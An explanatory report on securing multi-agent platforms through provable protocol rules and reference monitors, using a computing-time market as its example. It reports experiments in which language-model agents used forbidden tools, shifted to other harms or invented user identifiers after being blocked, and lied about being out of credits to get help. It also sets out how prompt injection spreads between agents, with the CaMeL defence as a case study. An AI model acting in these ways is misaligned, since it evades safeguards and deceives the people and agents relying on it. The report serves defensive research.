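# Guaranteeing the rules of interaction instead of certifying each AI agent

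## Why guarantee the rules rather than the agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as bidding, sending messages or making payments, on behalf of its owner, a person or firm. Most current agents consist of a large language model, which produces text in response to text, and ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Agents of different owners trade, negotiate or hand tasks to one another on a platform. The platform's operator applies a protocol, the set of rules that determines which actions participants may take, in what order, and what each action causes.

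One way to seek assurance that such a platform will not do serious harm is to examine and certify each agent. Another is to prove a property of the protocol that holds no matter which agents take part. Similarly, a bank that declines every payment larger than the account balance does not need to know whether its customers are trustworthy.

The choice between guaranteeing the rules and certifying each agent has become a practical one because agents are starting to cross company boundaries. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may join under agreed rules (the "federated" case), or agents may meet on an open network with no common authority. The firms consulted for the report in mid-2026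 seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, though consumers' agents had begun to use companies' services. The choice matters most in the federated case, because there are common rules to work on and no single party can inspect everybody's agents.

### What a certificate covers

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes certification as a set of tools for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent. A claim might concern which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human review, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. The closest everyday equivalent is the certificate a browser uses to check who owns a website.

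Some of these claims are easy to check, but a claim that an agent will never break a safety constraint is much harder to check, and Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on it. Inspectors can also do their job badly. A firm called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

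Even if the inspector is honest and competent, the tests only support the claim that the agent is safe in the environment where it was tested. In a market, an agent's environment includes the other agents, and their owners can retrain or replace them the day after the test.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a small, precise example of the problem. One agent sends the number 7 to its partner and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7, and otherwise stops. Both pass when tested alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message. When they are connected, the receiver gets the 7 and runs the program.

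A list of approved agents cannot allow every safe pair while excluding every unsafe one. Suppose there is also a second sender that sends 8 and a second receiver that reacts only to 8. The 7-sender is safe with the 8-receiver, and the 8-sender is safe with the 7-receiver, so allowing both pairs means approving all four agents. The list then also allows the 7-sender with the 7-receiver, which is unsafe. An inspector could avoid this by rejecting every agent that runs a program when it receives a message, but that would ban many harmless combinations.

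Franco and Gershenson show that certifying the whole population at once is possible in principle when every agent has bounded memory and running time, because the joint system then has finitely many configurations. But each added agent multiplies the number of possible configurations, so 200 agents with ten internal states each can have up to 10^200 joint configurations. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no method stays fast as the population grows unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal, which computer scientists believe they are not. This is true even when each agent is a table small enough to check completely on its own. These are worst-case results, and a particular population may be easy to analyse, but the analysis would have to be repeated whenever any owner updated an agent.

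Real agents are more complicated than senders of 7s, and they adapt. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems deeply non-stationary, because each agent's behaviour changes the conditions that the others face. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of this with language models. The experiment ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with identical roles, rules and starting resources. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. The ten agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and committed no punches, thefts or arson. The ten on Grok 4.1 Fast were all gone within four days. In the mixed town three agents survived, and agents behaved differently from those on the same model in the single-model towns. The published figures come from one representative run per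 town, although the team reports that the broad pattern recurred, and newer models have since replaced these. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on which other agents are around it, but we don't know how strong this effect would be in a real market.

Reid and colleagues point out that repeated interaction in markets also pushes adaptation towards strategies that extract more, whether or not the agents' owners approve. An organisation that configures its agents to limit their use of a common resource soon loses out to those that do not, so Reid and colleagues want the common framework to enforce such limits. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that agents that each faithfully pursue their owner's goal can end up colluding to divide up a market, even though an audit of any one of them finds nothing wrong. *The 2026 Singapore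 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for behaviour that emerges from interaction even when every agent has passed its own evaluation. That is sensible, but such tests cover only some populations of agents and may not include the ones that form later.

### The case for working on the rules

Chan and colleagues call the alternative agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and protocols outside the agents that mediate how they affect one another and the world. They compare it to road safety, where every country combines driver training with measures on the road itself, such as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. In their account, agent infrastructure has three functions, which are to tie actions to agents and the people answerable for them, to shape interactions, and to help detect and undo harm. Certification falls under the first function,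 so they don't oppose it, but they think that training and testing individual agents is not enough.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first arise as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. Most safety research assumes instead that it will arrive as one model from one developer, who can test it before release. In the paper's example, four agents together produce a financial report that none could produce alone. One coordinates, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend.

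They argue that economic incentives push the same way. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper specialists, and standard message formats make the specialists easy to connect. The resulting system can form without anyone intending it, and nobody can test it before it exists. Making it safe then means governing how the agents interact.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

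1. Market design: gated channels to the outside world, fees on actions that burden others, tamper-resistant records, identities tied to legal owners, and circuit breakers that slow or halt activity when a risk measure crosses a threshold.
2. Baseline agent safety: minimum requirements that each agent must meet before entry and while it takes part.
3. Monitoring and oversight, by software and by independent people with the authority to intervene.
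4. Regulatory mechanisms, including liability, insurance, standards and international coordination.

Market design comes first because it sets the terms for everything else. It is also arguably easier to work with than the inside of a model, which is opaque, because people can write down, read and change a market's rules and transactions.

This proposal has not been tested in experiments. The patchwork forecast may turn out wrong, but that matters little here because Tomašev and colleagues apply the same framework to markets among systems that are each generally capable. The layering is a greater concern. They claim it is robust provided the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated, which is doubtful if, as Reid and colleagues expect, many firms' agents run on the same few commercial models. A monitor built on one of those models may miss exactly the errors that the agents make.

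Market design can also reintroduce reliance on an opaque model. Tomašev and colleagues want to govern complicated tasks with smart contracts, which are programs that release a payment when a stated condition holds. Ordinary code cannot judge whether a legal memo is good, so they add an "AI judge". A proof about the contract then covers what happens after the verdict, but not the verdict itself.

A further objection to relying on rules is that everyone depends on them and a mistake is hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to exchange routes for traffic. It has no way to verify a claimed route. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took the site down worldwide, and networks have since been slow to adopt a verifiable version. A bad protocol can harm every participant at once, not just the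 counterparties of one bad agent. This seems to me more a reason to prove things about the rules before anybody depends on them than to go back to certifying agents.

### The form of a protocol guarantee

In this report's running example, 200 agents from different firms trade hours of computing time on one platform. Each agent has a prepaid account of $1,000, and the platform refuses any order above $50. When the platform accepts an order to buy, it sets the money aside at once, then later either pays the seller or refunds the buyer, so nobody can trade on credit. Reid and colleagues would call this a federated market because the firms accept common rules but can't see inside each other's agents.

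A protocol guarantee for such a market has this form:

*For every behaviour of the participants within a stated class, property P holds in every reachable state.*

The state is everything the platform records at a given moment, such as balances, open orders and hours owed. A state is reachable if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it from the start. The stated class is the participant assumption, which is what the guarantee assumes about how participants behave. No particular agent appears in the statement, so an owner can swap one model for another and the guarantee still holds as long as the new agent's behaviour falls within the class.

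The usual way to prove a guarantee of this kind is to find an invariant, a statement about the state that holds at the start and after every permitted step. One example is "no account's free balance is below zero", where the free balance is the money not set aside for open orders. Each account starts at $1,000, so the statement holds at the start. The platform accepts an order worth *v* dollars only if *v* is at most 50 and at most the free balance *b*, so the remaining balance, *b* − *v*, is at least zero. Refunds and sales only add money, and no other step changes the balance. The statement therefore holds in every reachable state, and the proof doesn't depend on what the agents are trying to do. A second invariant is that free balances and money set aside add up to $200,000 if there are no fees, deposits or withdrawals, because every step only moves money from one place to another.

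This proves only that no owner can end up in debt to the market. An agent can still waste its whole $1,000 on twenty bad orders, possibly within a second. If 200 agents each place one permitted $50 order at once, they create $10,000 of demand, which may push the price to any level. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) identifies this as perhaps the most fundamental challenge in containing agents: sequences of individually permissible actions can together violate the system's constraints. Property P therefore has to describe the whole market if it is to prevent market-wide harm. It also covers only what the platform records. If a seller reports delivering hours on a machine that was switched off, every balance can be correct even though the buyer received nothing.

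"No free balance falls below zero" is a safety property, which is a statement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as every accepted order ending in a purchase or a refund. Designers need both kinds, because a platform that refused every order would satisfy the safety property but be useless.

An auditor can find the moment in the log when a safety property failed, but no finite log can prove that a liveness property has failed, because the required event might still happen later. Designers often solve this by adding a deadline. "A refund within one hour" is a safety property, so an auditor can check it. Deadlines also help when a participant doesn't cooperate. If the platform returned a buyer's money only after the seller replied, a silent seller could hold it up indefinitely. If orders expire after an hour, the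 buyer gets the money back then even if the seller never replies.

### What a guarantee assumes about participants

Many properties that people want from a market do not follow from the rules alone. Whether prices stay near the competitive level depends on how participants choose their bids, so a proof has to assume something about that. The assumptions that matter for agents are these:

| Assumption | What participants may do | What a designer might prove for the computing-time market |
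|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary behaviour | Anything at all, including malicious or senseless orders | No free balance falls below zero |
| Payoff-maximising | Choose whatever pays their owner best | Under a suitable auction, sellers report their true costs |
| Learning | Adjust their bids in the light of past results | Under some auctions, long-run average outcomes stay within a known bound |
| Colluding or using many identities | Coordinate with others, or run several accounts for one owner | Certain groups cannot gain by misreporting together |
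| Dishonest platform operator (a separate question) | The operator may drop, reorder or alter orders | Participants can detect a changed record |

A guarantee that assumes less about agents is stronger, because whatever holds for every behaviour in a large class also holds for every behaviour in a smaller class within it. The proof about balances allows every account to do anything, so it covers maximisers, learners and account holders who conspire. A theorem about maximisers, however, does not cover an agent that makes mistakes. The classes in the middle rows of the table do not each contain the one before, since a learner makes errors that a perfect maximiser would avoid.

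A designer who assumes less about how agents behave can prove fewer properties. For example, nobody can show that a market will produce sensible prices if the bids make no sense. A prudent designer therefore ensures that the limits on loss hold however the agents behave, and relies on stronger assumptions only for properties, such as efficiency, whose failure the owners can tolerate.

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, and this is a fairly realistic assumption for language-model agents. An attacker can take over an agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires that an agent be unable to exceed the authority its owner delegated, even when an attacker controls its output entirely.

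The simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues show the difference between a rule that software enforces and one that agents only read. The designers prohibited theft and arson in the towns' constitution, the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions, but left the tools for stealing and burning in place, and agents in several towns used them. By contrast, agents could vote only at the town hall, because the software blocked any attempt from elsewhere, whatever the agent argued.

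Assuming that participants maximise their payoff lets a designer guarantee much more. Strategy-proof mechanisms rely on this assumption. They turn reports or bids into an allocation and payments, and truthful reporting is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put agents built on two different language models into the same auction. The predicted behaviour held essentially perfectly with one model and barely at all with the other. The theorem still held, since truthful reporting was the best choice for both, but the assumption that an agent would make the best choice failed for the second model. A designer who had tested only the first model would not have seen this failure.

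Learning agents do not have to work out the best action in advance. The standard model is the no-regret learner, an algorithm that in the long run does about as well, on average, as the best fixed action in hindsight. Guarantees for such learners typically cover averages over many rounds, so a learner can meet them and still do badly in its first week. Learners can also collude tacitly, keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

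A different problem arises when one party controls many accounts. A firm that opens ten accounts in the computing-time market can have $10,000 at stake and place ten $50 orders at once. Every per-account invariant still holds, but any limit the operator meant to apply per firm has no effect. Accounts that look independent but answer to one party are called Sybil identities. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

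The operator differs from the rest of the list because all the guarantees so far assume that somebody applies the rules as written. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) explicitly states that its formal guarantees for multi-agent systems require honest signing, independently controlled credentials, a trusted verifier and a check on every protected action. Tomašev and colleagues warn that, in a whole economy, whoever captures the central infrastructure can disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. In the computing-time market, an operator with write access to the ledger can push a balance below zero in one edit, even if no agent misbehaves.

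## Refusing forbidden actions before they take effect

A reference monitor is code outside the agents that checks each action and accepts or refuses it before it takes effect. In the computing-time market, it is the part of the platform that receives an order, looks up the sender's balance, and either books the order or returns an error. Operating systems use one to decide whether a program may open a file. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), runs its check when an agent calls a tool, so its rules concern tool calls, approvals and messages between agents instead of machine instructions.

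A monitor doesn't have to predict what agents will propose, so it can support a guarantee that assumes nothing about them. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has a central theorem that covers every sequence of actions a language model could propose, and shows that whatever the monitor allows satisfies the contract. The assumptions are all about the monitor. Every action that matters must pass through it (complete mediation), it must correctly extract the facts about each action, such as who is acting and on what, and agents must be unable to alter its rules or memory.

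These conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose the market also has a web page where employees of the member firms can enter orders by hand, and the programmers forgot to add the balance check there. An agent that can use a browser may find that page, and then the guarantee no longer covers its account.

### The proof for the computing-time market

The earlier argument about free balances gave the main idea. A full proof also needs an exact list of the steps that can move money. Call the money that an open order has set aside its reserve. There are three such steps:

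1. **Accepting an order.** An agent proposes to spend up to *v* dollars. The monitor accepts if *v* is above 0, at most 50, and at most the account's free balance *b*. The platform then lowers the free balance to *b* − *v* and opens an order with a reserve of *v*. Otherwise nothing changes.
2. **Trading.** An open order with reserve *r* buys hours at a price *p* between 0 and *r*. The seller's free balance rises by *p*, the buyer's rises by *r* − *p*, and the order closes.
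3. **Refunding.** The buyer's free balance rises by *r* and the order closes.

The invariant has three parts: (a) no free balance is below zero, (b) every open order has a positive reserve, and (c) all free balances and reserves add up to $200,000.

All three parts hold at the start, when there are no open orders. Suppose they hold before some step. If the step accepts an order, the new balance *b* − *v* is at least zero because *v* is at most *b*, the new reserve is positive because *v* is, and *v* dollars have moved from a balance to a reserve. If the step is a trade, two balances rise by nonnegative amounts that add up to the *r* dollars that leave the reserve. If it is a refund, one balance rises by *r*, which is positive by part (b), and the same *r* leaves the reserve. So all three parts hold after the step, and by induction they hold after any number of steps in any order, regardless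 of who proposed them or why.

The proof fails without part (b). Suppose a programmer checks only that *v* is at most 50 and at most the free balance. An agent then places an order for −$100, which passes both tests. The free balance rises to $1,100, and the reserve of −$100 keeps the total at $200,000. The agent spends the $1,100 on 22 ordinary orders. When the negative order expires, the platform "refunds" −$100, leaving the account $100 in debt. Someone testing the platform with sensible orders would probably miss this error, but someone attempting the induction would notice it at the refund step, because they couldn't show that a refund never lowers a balance.

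The proof also assumes that each step is indivisible. If the platform checks two $50 orders against the same $50 balance before booking either, and then books both, the account ends up at −$50. The platform therefore has to check the balance and subtract the order amount in one operation.

Realistic rule sets are longer than this. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, has 24 rules plus many allowlists and exemptions. *Tether* uses a language model either to write an induction proof that the policy is safe or to find a sequence of actions that breaks it. A program called Lean then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

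### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of mechanisms that watch a system's steps and stop the system when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has access to the past and to the proposed step. It has no information about what the system will do later, or about what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions on any policy that it can enforce:

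- The policy must judge each execution (each complete sequence of steps) by itself, without comparing it to other possible executions.
- If the policy rejects the beginning of an execution, it must reject every continuation. The system might halt at any point, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- If the policy rejects an execution, it must already reject some finite beginning of it, since the monitor has to step in at a definite moment.

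Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property. Monitors of this kind can therefore enforce safety properties at most.

A monitor that can only refuse actions cannot enforce liveness properties such as "every accepted order ends in a purchase or a refund". Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but the seller can still do nothing. A market designer can partly get around this by withholding payment until the platform has recorded delivery. This rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it, and it leaves an idle seller unpaid.

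The first condition excludes many rules about secrets. Whether an agent's bids reveal its owner's budget depends on what it would have bid with a different budget, and a log of its actions does not contain that. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) concludes that, for the same reason, the guardrails around language-model agents cannot enforce rules about the purpose for which an agent uses information. A designer can still enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the desired one, such as forbidding all outside messages once an agent has read a confidential file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

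Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by refusing actions. An auditor can check from the log whether every refund arrived within an hour, but a monitor cannot ensure this by refusing actions, because it cannot stop time from passing. The platform has to issue the refund itself, and the guarantee then depends on its software running when the hour is up. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this limit by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. In the computing-time market, a mechanism can observe a seller switching off its machine but cannot prevent it.

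Schneider's monitor terminates the offending program, whereas a market would usually refuse the order and let the agent try something else. Schneider shows that allowing refusal does not change which policies are enforceable. However, according to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies the theory to tool-using agents, a mechanism that can suppress an action and reinsert it later enforces a larger class of policies.

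A platform can also enforce several policies at once by running their monitors in tandem, because forbidding more actions never breaks a safety property. It can break liveness, however. For example, if one rule forbids sellers from listing hours before they have paid a deposit, and another forbids deposits from accounts with no hours listed, no seller can ever start.

A monitor also has to decide whether to refuse an action before the action takes effect. The rule must therefore be decidable, meaning that a program can always answer yes or no in finite time. The program can use only the form of the action (the sender, the tool and its arguments) and its place in the record of what came before. The form is enough to check "Refuse orders above $50", but checking "Refuse orders above the free balance" also requires the record. "Refuse orders intended to manipulate the price" cannot work, because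 two agents with identical histories may send identical orders, one to move the price and the other because its owner needs the hours. The monitor receives the same input in both cases and gives the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them.

Free text raises a similar problem. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that censoring text by its meaning can be undecidable, and that an attacker can assemble a forbidden output from permitted pieces. The paper therefore uses a rule language in which every check is certain to finish. A platform could instead use a language model to judge whether a message is acceptable, but this has the same weakness as the AI judge in a smart contract.

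Deciding by form puts a burden on whoever writes the rule. Schneider's example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, works only if the designer has found every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system.

### Refusal and punishment in a simulated town

Refusal stops whatever actions the rule describes, so no experiment is needed to show that. Experiments can show what agents do after a refusal, and whether punishing forbidden actions after they happen would work just as well.

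Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied both questions in a version of Emergence World, a simulated town created by Akkil and colleagues. In the original town, agents could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect. The original engine isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the released prompts, character profiles and logs, and tuned it in pilot runs until it turned violent.

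Their town has ten agents, 25 places and 39 tools. Each agent takes one turn per simulated hour. Four of the tools count as crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing, and setting fire to buildings. Every agent runs on the same Grok model, because the Grok town was among the most violent in the original experiment.

Study 1 tested seven settings in 21 runs, three per setting, each lasting three simulated days. In the baseline setting, the engine carried out every action. In the second, it still carried out every action but also stored each one as a signed entry in a permanent record. In the third, it refused all use of the four crime tools. The other four settings allowed each crime up to a limit, which the researchers based on Australian crime rates multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100.

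Signed records alone made no clear difference to the number of crimes. The three runs with them averaged 8.7, against 12.3 in the baseline, but individual baseline runs ranged from 0 to 33. With refusal, the engine blocked 87 attempts and there were no crimes. But in one of the three runs with refusal, only three agents survived, because the others ran out of energy.

No run with a budget exceeded it, but in one of them the agents used up the budget for intimidation and then moved on to punching. A rule against one form of harm can redirect agents to another, which is often worse. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar behavior on a customer-service benchmark: after a monitor blocked a direct violation, models found other unsafe routes and invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A designer should therefore list the harmful actions together and ask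 what an agent would try if each one were blocked.

Study 2 compared refusal with punishment. The researchers made crime profitable by letting it raise an agent's Influence, a score that determined its wages. Victims and witnesses could report crimes at the police station, and the engine punished the offender if it found the report proven. In one condition the chance of proof matched real police figures from New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. These are the totals over five runs of each condition:

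| What the platform did | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punished on witness evidence | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punished on signed records | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refused crimes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six further runs without the effects of Influence showed no clear change in crime, which brought the study to 26 runs.

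Anchor is an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". It committed 827 of the study's 917 crimes. When punishment was possible, the other agents committed fewer crimes but Anchor committed more, so the total was higher than without enforcement.

This was a weak test of punishment, because few victims walked to the police station. In Study 3, agents could file a report from anywhere. Five two-day runs using witnesses as evidence produced 154 crimes, and five using signed records produced 118. About a third of crimes now led to a report. Signed records proved 92% of the reports, and witnesses proved 42%.

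Anchor still committed 86% of the crimes. It received 54 of the 57 punishments, and the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Across the ten runs, offenders also committed 32 crimes against the agents who had reported them.

Part of the explanation is that the penalties were too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence and that a proven report took away 210. With one crime in three reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points on signed records and 34 on witness evidence, both less than the gain. At that reporting rate, a penalty would have to exceed roughly 240 points to outweigh the gain, even if proof were certain. Larger penalties might deter an agent that weighs gains against losses, but they probably wouldn't have deterred Anchor, which in its written reasoning treated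 being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

The studies' three authors have a stake in the result, because all three designed the rule system that refuses actions and two of them also designed the protocol that keeps the signed record. They registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run, and published the code and data, which protects against selective reporting but not against choosing a test that suits the product. The result of zero crimes under refusal confirms that the software worked as written, but it is also nearly true by definition, since a crime was a call to one of four tools and the engine refused calls to those four.

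The results on punishment are more informative but narrow, because they come from one model, a few short runs and essentially one offender. The researchers also told agents in their prompts how certain proof was, so we cannot separate the effect of the proof from the effect of announcing it. One honest engine applied the rules throughout, so, as the authors acknowledge, an ordinary central log and filter would have worked as well in these three studies. Only their fourth study, in which the platform operator could cheat, tested whether a shared record was needed.

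### A mediator compared with sanctions and a court

Punishment might have failed only because Anchor wanted conflict. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested agents with a more ordinary motive. Its market had 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, each told to maximise its own utility, with no obligation to cooperate. Each agent could produce one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. The agents therefore had to barter, and one could cheat by taking the other side's goods without delivering its own.

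Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. After round 50 they began adding "trolls", simple programs that always cheated, until there were 16 of them. Under the most successful rules, two agents could hand a trade to a mediator in the software, which carried out both sides so that neither agent could cheat. The mediator is another form of refusal, but agents chose whether to use it, and they did so for 58% of trades.

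With the mediator, honest agents earned an average of 1,556 over the whole run, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to one another. They earned 852 with a court that charged a fee to hear complaints, and 685 when agents could pay to punish each other. With enforceable contracts that carried a penalty for breach, they earned 1,130, which was also less than with talk alone. The contracts took several steps to negotiate and sign, and agents completed less than a quarter as many trades.

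Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for sanctions to free-riding, with each agent leaving costly punishment to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished anyone, earnings should have been about the same as with talk alone. The court and the sanctions were also far behind talk alone in the first 50 rounds, before there were any trolls (206 and 189, against 318). It seems more likely that these institutions imposed costs of their own on agents who would otherwise have traded. The mediator was free to use, so the experiment compares institutions that differ in cost as well as in whether they prevent or punish.

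Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, and some of the published numbers suggest that chance plays a large role. In a second phase, they replaced the simple trolls with language-model agents and rewrote the agents' instructions six times to make them more destructive. Honest agents' earnings rose by 14% with the first version and fell by 13.3% with the last. Ng and Shen attribute the rise to extra trading opportunities, but variation between runs could also produce differences of this size. The gap between the mediator and the court is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

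The result is consistent with Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, which used a different model and a different kind of offender. It applies only partly to the computing-time market. In the simulation, the mediator controlled the goods and could exchange them in one step. A platform that sells hours on other people's machines controls only the money, so it can withhold payment but cannot make the owners provide the hours.

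### The cost in useful actions

Every rule that blocks actions based on their form will also block some harmless ones. For example, a firm that needs a $60 block of computing time cannot buy it in one order if the limit is $50. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed only four of 39 tools, all four harmful, and did not measure what honest agents lost.

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, is the most closely studied example of this trade-off. It splits an agent into two language models. One reads the owner's request and writes a complete program for carrying it out, before it has seen any emails, web pages or other untrusted data. The other reads the untrusted data but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against the security policy. Instructions hidden in a web page therefore cannot add a step to the program. In the original tests, CaMeL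 solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Newer models give a wider range of figures. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams in which one agent hands out work to several specialists. They used a version of AgentDojo adapted to such teams, and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The table gives the share of harmless tasks completed, first without a defence and then with CaMeL on each agent:

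| Model | Adapted AgentDojo | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% → 73% | 88% → 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% → 84% | 88% → 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% → 38% | 81% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% → 42% | 76% → 55% |

Claude Fable 5 refused to attempt some AgentDojo tasks, apparently because the benchmark looks like an attack. The figures for the model leave out those tasks. Including them lowers its success rate from 69% to 54%.

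Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less. That fits the results on the adapted AgentDojo, but on AssetOpsBench Claude Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1 did. The margins of error are mostly between 6 and 10 percentage points, so small differences mean little. In late 2026, a strong model with this kind of defence seems to lose 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the tasks. The original seven-point figure came from a single agent, so it is not directly comparable with these.

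Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan in advance. If a database query returned something unexpected, an ordinary agent could add another step, whereas a CaMeL agent could only follow branches already in its program.

The benefit also varies by model. Without a defence, attacks on the adapted AgentDojo succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. The defence is still useful for the newer model because a real attacker can keep trying new attacks beyond the benchmark's fixed set. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that, in large-scale testing, adaptive attacks have broken every frontier model tested.

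They also found that protecting each agent separately was not enough, because one agent would copy untrusted text into its instructions to a second agent, which treated them as its owner's request. After they added a separate channel for untrusted data, no attack succeeded. The change lowered GPT-5.5's score by a further 7 points on the adapted AgentDojo and 3 on AssetOpsBench.

Refusing forbidden actions can also make agents more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks, each a few lines of code, that compare a tool call with the current state of a database. On a benchmark that scores the database's final state, these checks raised the share of tasks completed because they blocked mistakes that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. The balance check in the computing-time market may help similarly by alerting an agent that has lost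 track of its spending.

How much useful work a rule blocks depends largely on how much of an agent's behaviour it restricts. CaMeL constrains the whole plan, whereas a balance check affects only orders that the account couldn't pay for. Before enforcing a new rule, an operator can estimate how much useful work it would block by running it on past orders, counting the refusals, and asking the owners of a sample of the refused orders whether they had wanted them.

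### Harm through permitted messages

Agents can also do harm without taking any forbidden action. In Akkil and colleagues' experiment, the town whose agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no crime but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, though the ledger showed that it still had credits. Sending messages was allowed, so no rule about tools could have caught this.

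Ng and Shen's last and most damaging troll instructions relied on the same weakness. The trolls mentioned a real trade that anyone could look up, then added a claim that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They sent 1,099 such messages, along with 766 attractive offers on which they meant to cheat. In the 50 rounds after the first trolls arrived, trades between honest agents were 28.5% lower than with the simple trolls. Other researchers have also found sellers' agents misleading buyers' agents in agent marketplaces.

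Results from Akkil and colleagues suggest that refusing suspicious messages would also block truthful ones. They used a language model to flag possible deception and then checked each flag against the ledger and other records. In the town with mixed models, only 12 of 28 flags were confirmed. Seven were wrong, and nine concerned claims that nobody could verify. The classifier had flagged some true statements about thefts and fires as fabrications, so a monitor that refused every flagged message would have stopped agents from accurately reporting crimes.

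A platform can do better with claims about facts it records itself. If agents could attach a balance certified by the platform to a request for help, a false claim of poverty would be easy to spot. The computing-time market could do the same for unsold hours and past deliveries, and replace free text with fixed fields wherever those are enough for a trade. This doesn't help with claims about another agent's intentions, because the platform has no record of those.

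## Proving that the rules and their code are right

A reference monitor enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones. The order for −$100 got through because the monitor did exactly what its programmer had written. Designers therefore have to check that the rules are right, and then that the running software follows them.

The induction for the computing-time market was short because only three kinds of step move money. For longer rule sets, designers often start with a model checker, a program that searches a system's reachable states for one that breaks a stated property. Using a model checker usually takes less skill than writing a proof, and if the rules are wrong, it produces an example of how they fail.

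### Searching every reachable state

Suppose the market lets agents pass permissions to one another. There are three agents, A, B and C, and two permissions, one to buy hours and one to withdraw money. A starts with both, and B and C start with neither. To check the rules for passing on permissions, the designer writes a simplified description of the system, called a model, with four parts:

- The state lists every grant in force, meaning who has given which permission to whom. An agent holds a permission if it started with it or has received it in a grant.
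- The permitted steps are the ones that the rules allow. In this first version, the platform accepts a grant from any agent that holds at least one permission.
- The adversary steps are the things an attacker could do. Here, an attacker who controls B through prompt injection can make B request any grant.
- The invariant is that an agent can pass on only permissions it holds. In terms of the state, whenever one agent has granted a permission to another, the giver holds that permission.

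The model checker begins with the starting state, tries every possible step, and tests the invariant in each resulting state. It then does the same from each of those states until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of steps that led to it, which is called a counterexample.

This model has a two-step counterexample. A grants B permission to buy. B, which the attacker controls, then grants C permission to withdraw. The platform accepts the second grant because B holds a permission, even though it isn't the permission to withdraw. C can now empty an account without the agreement of anyone entitled to withdraw money.

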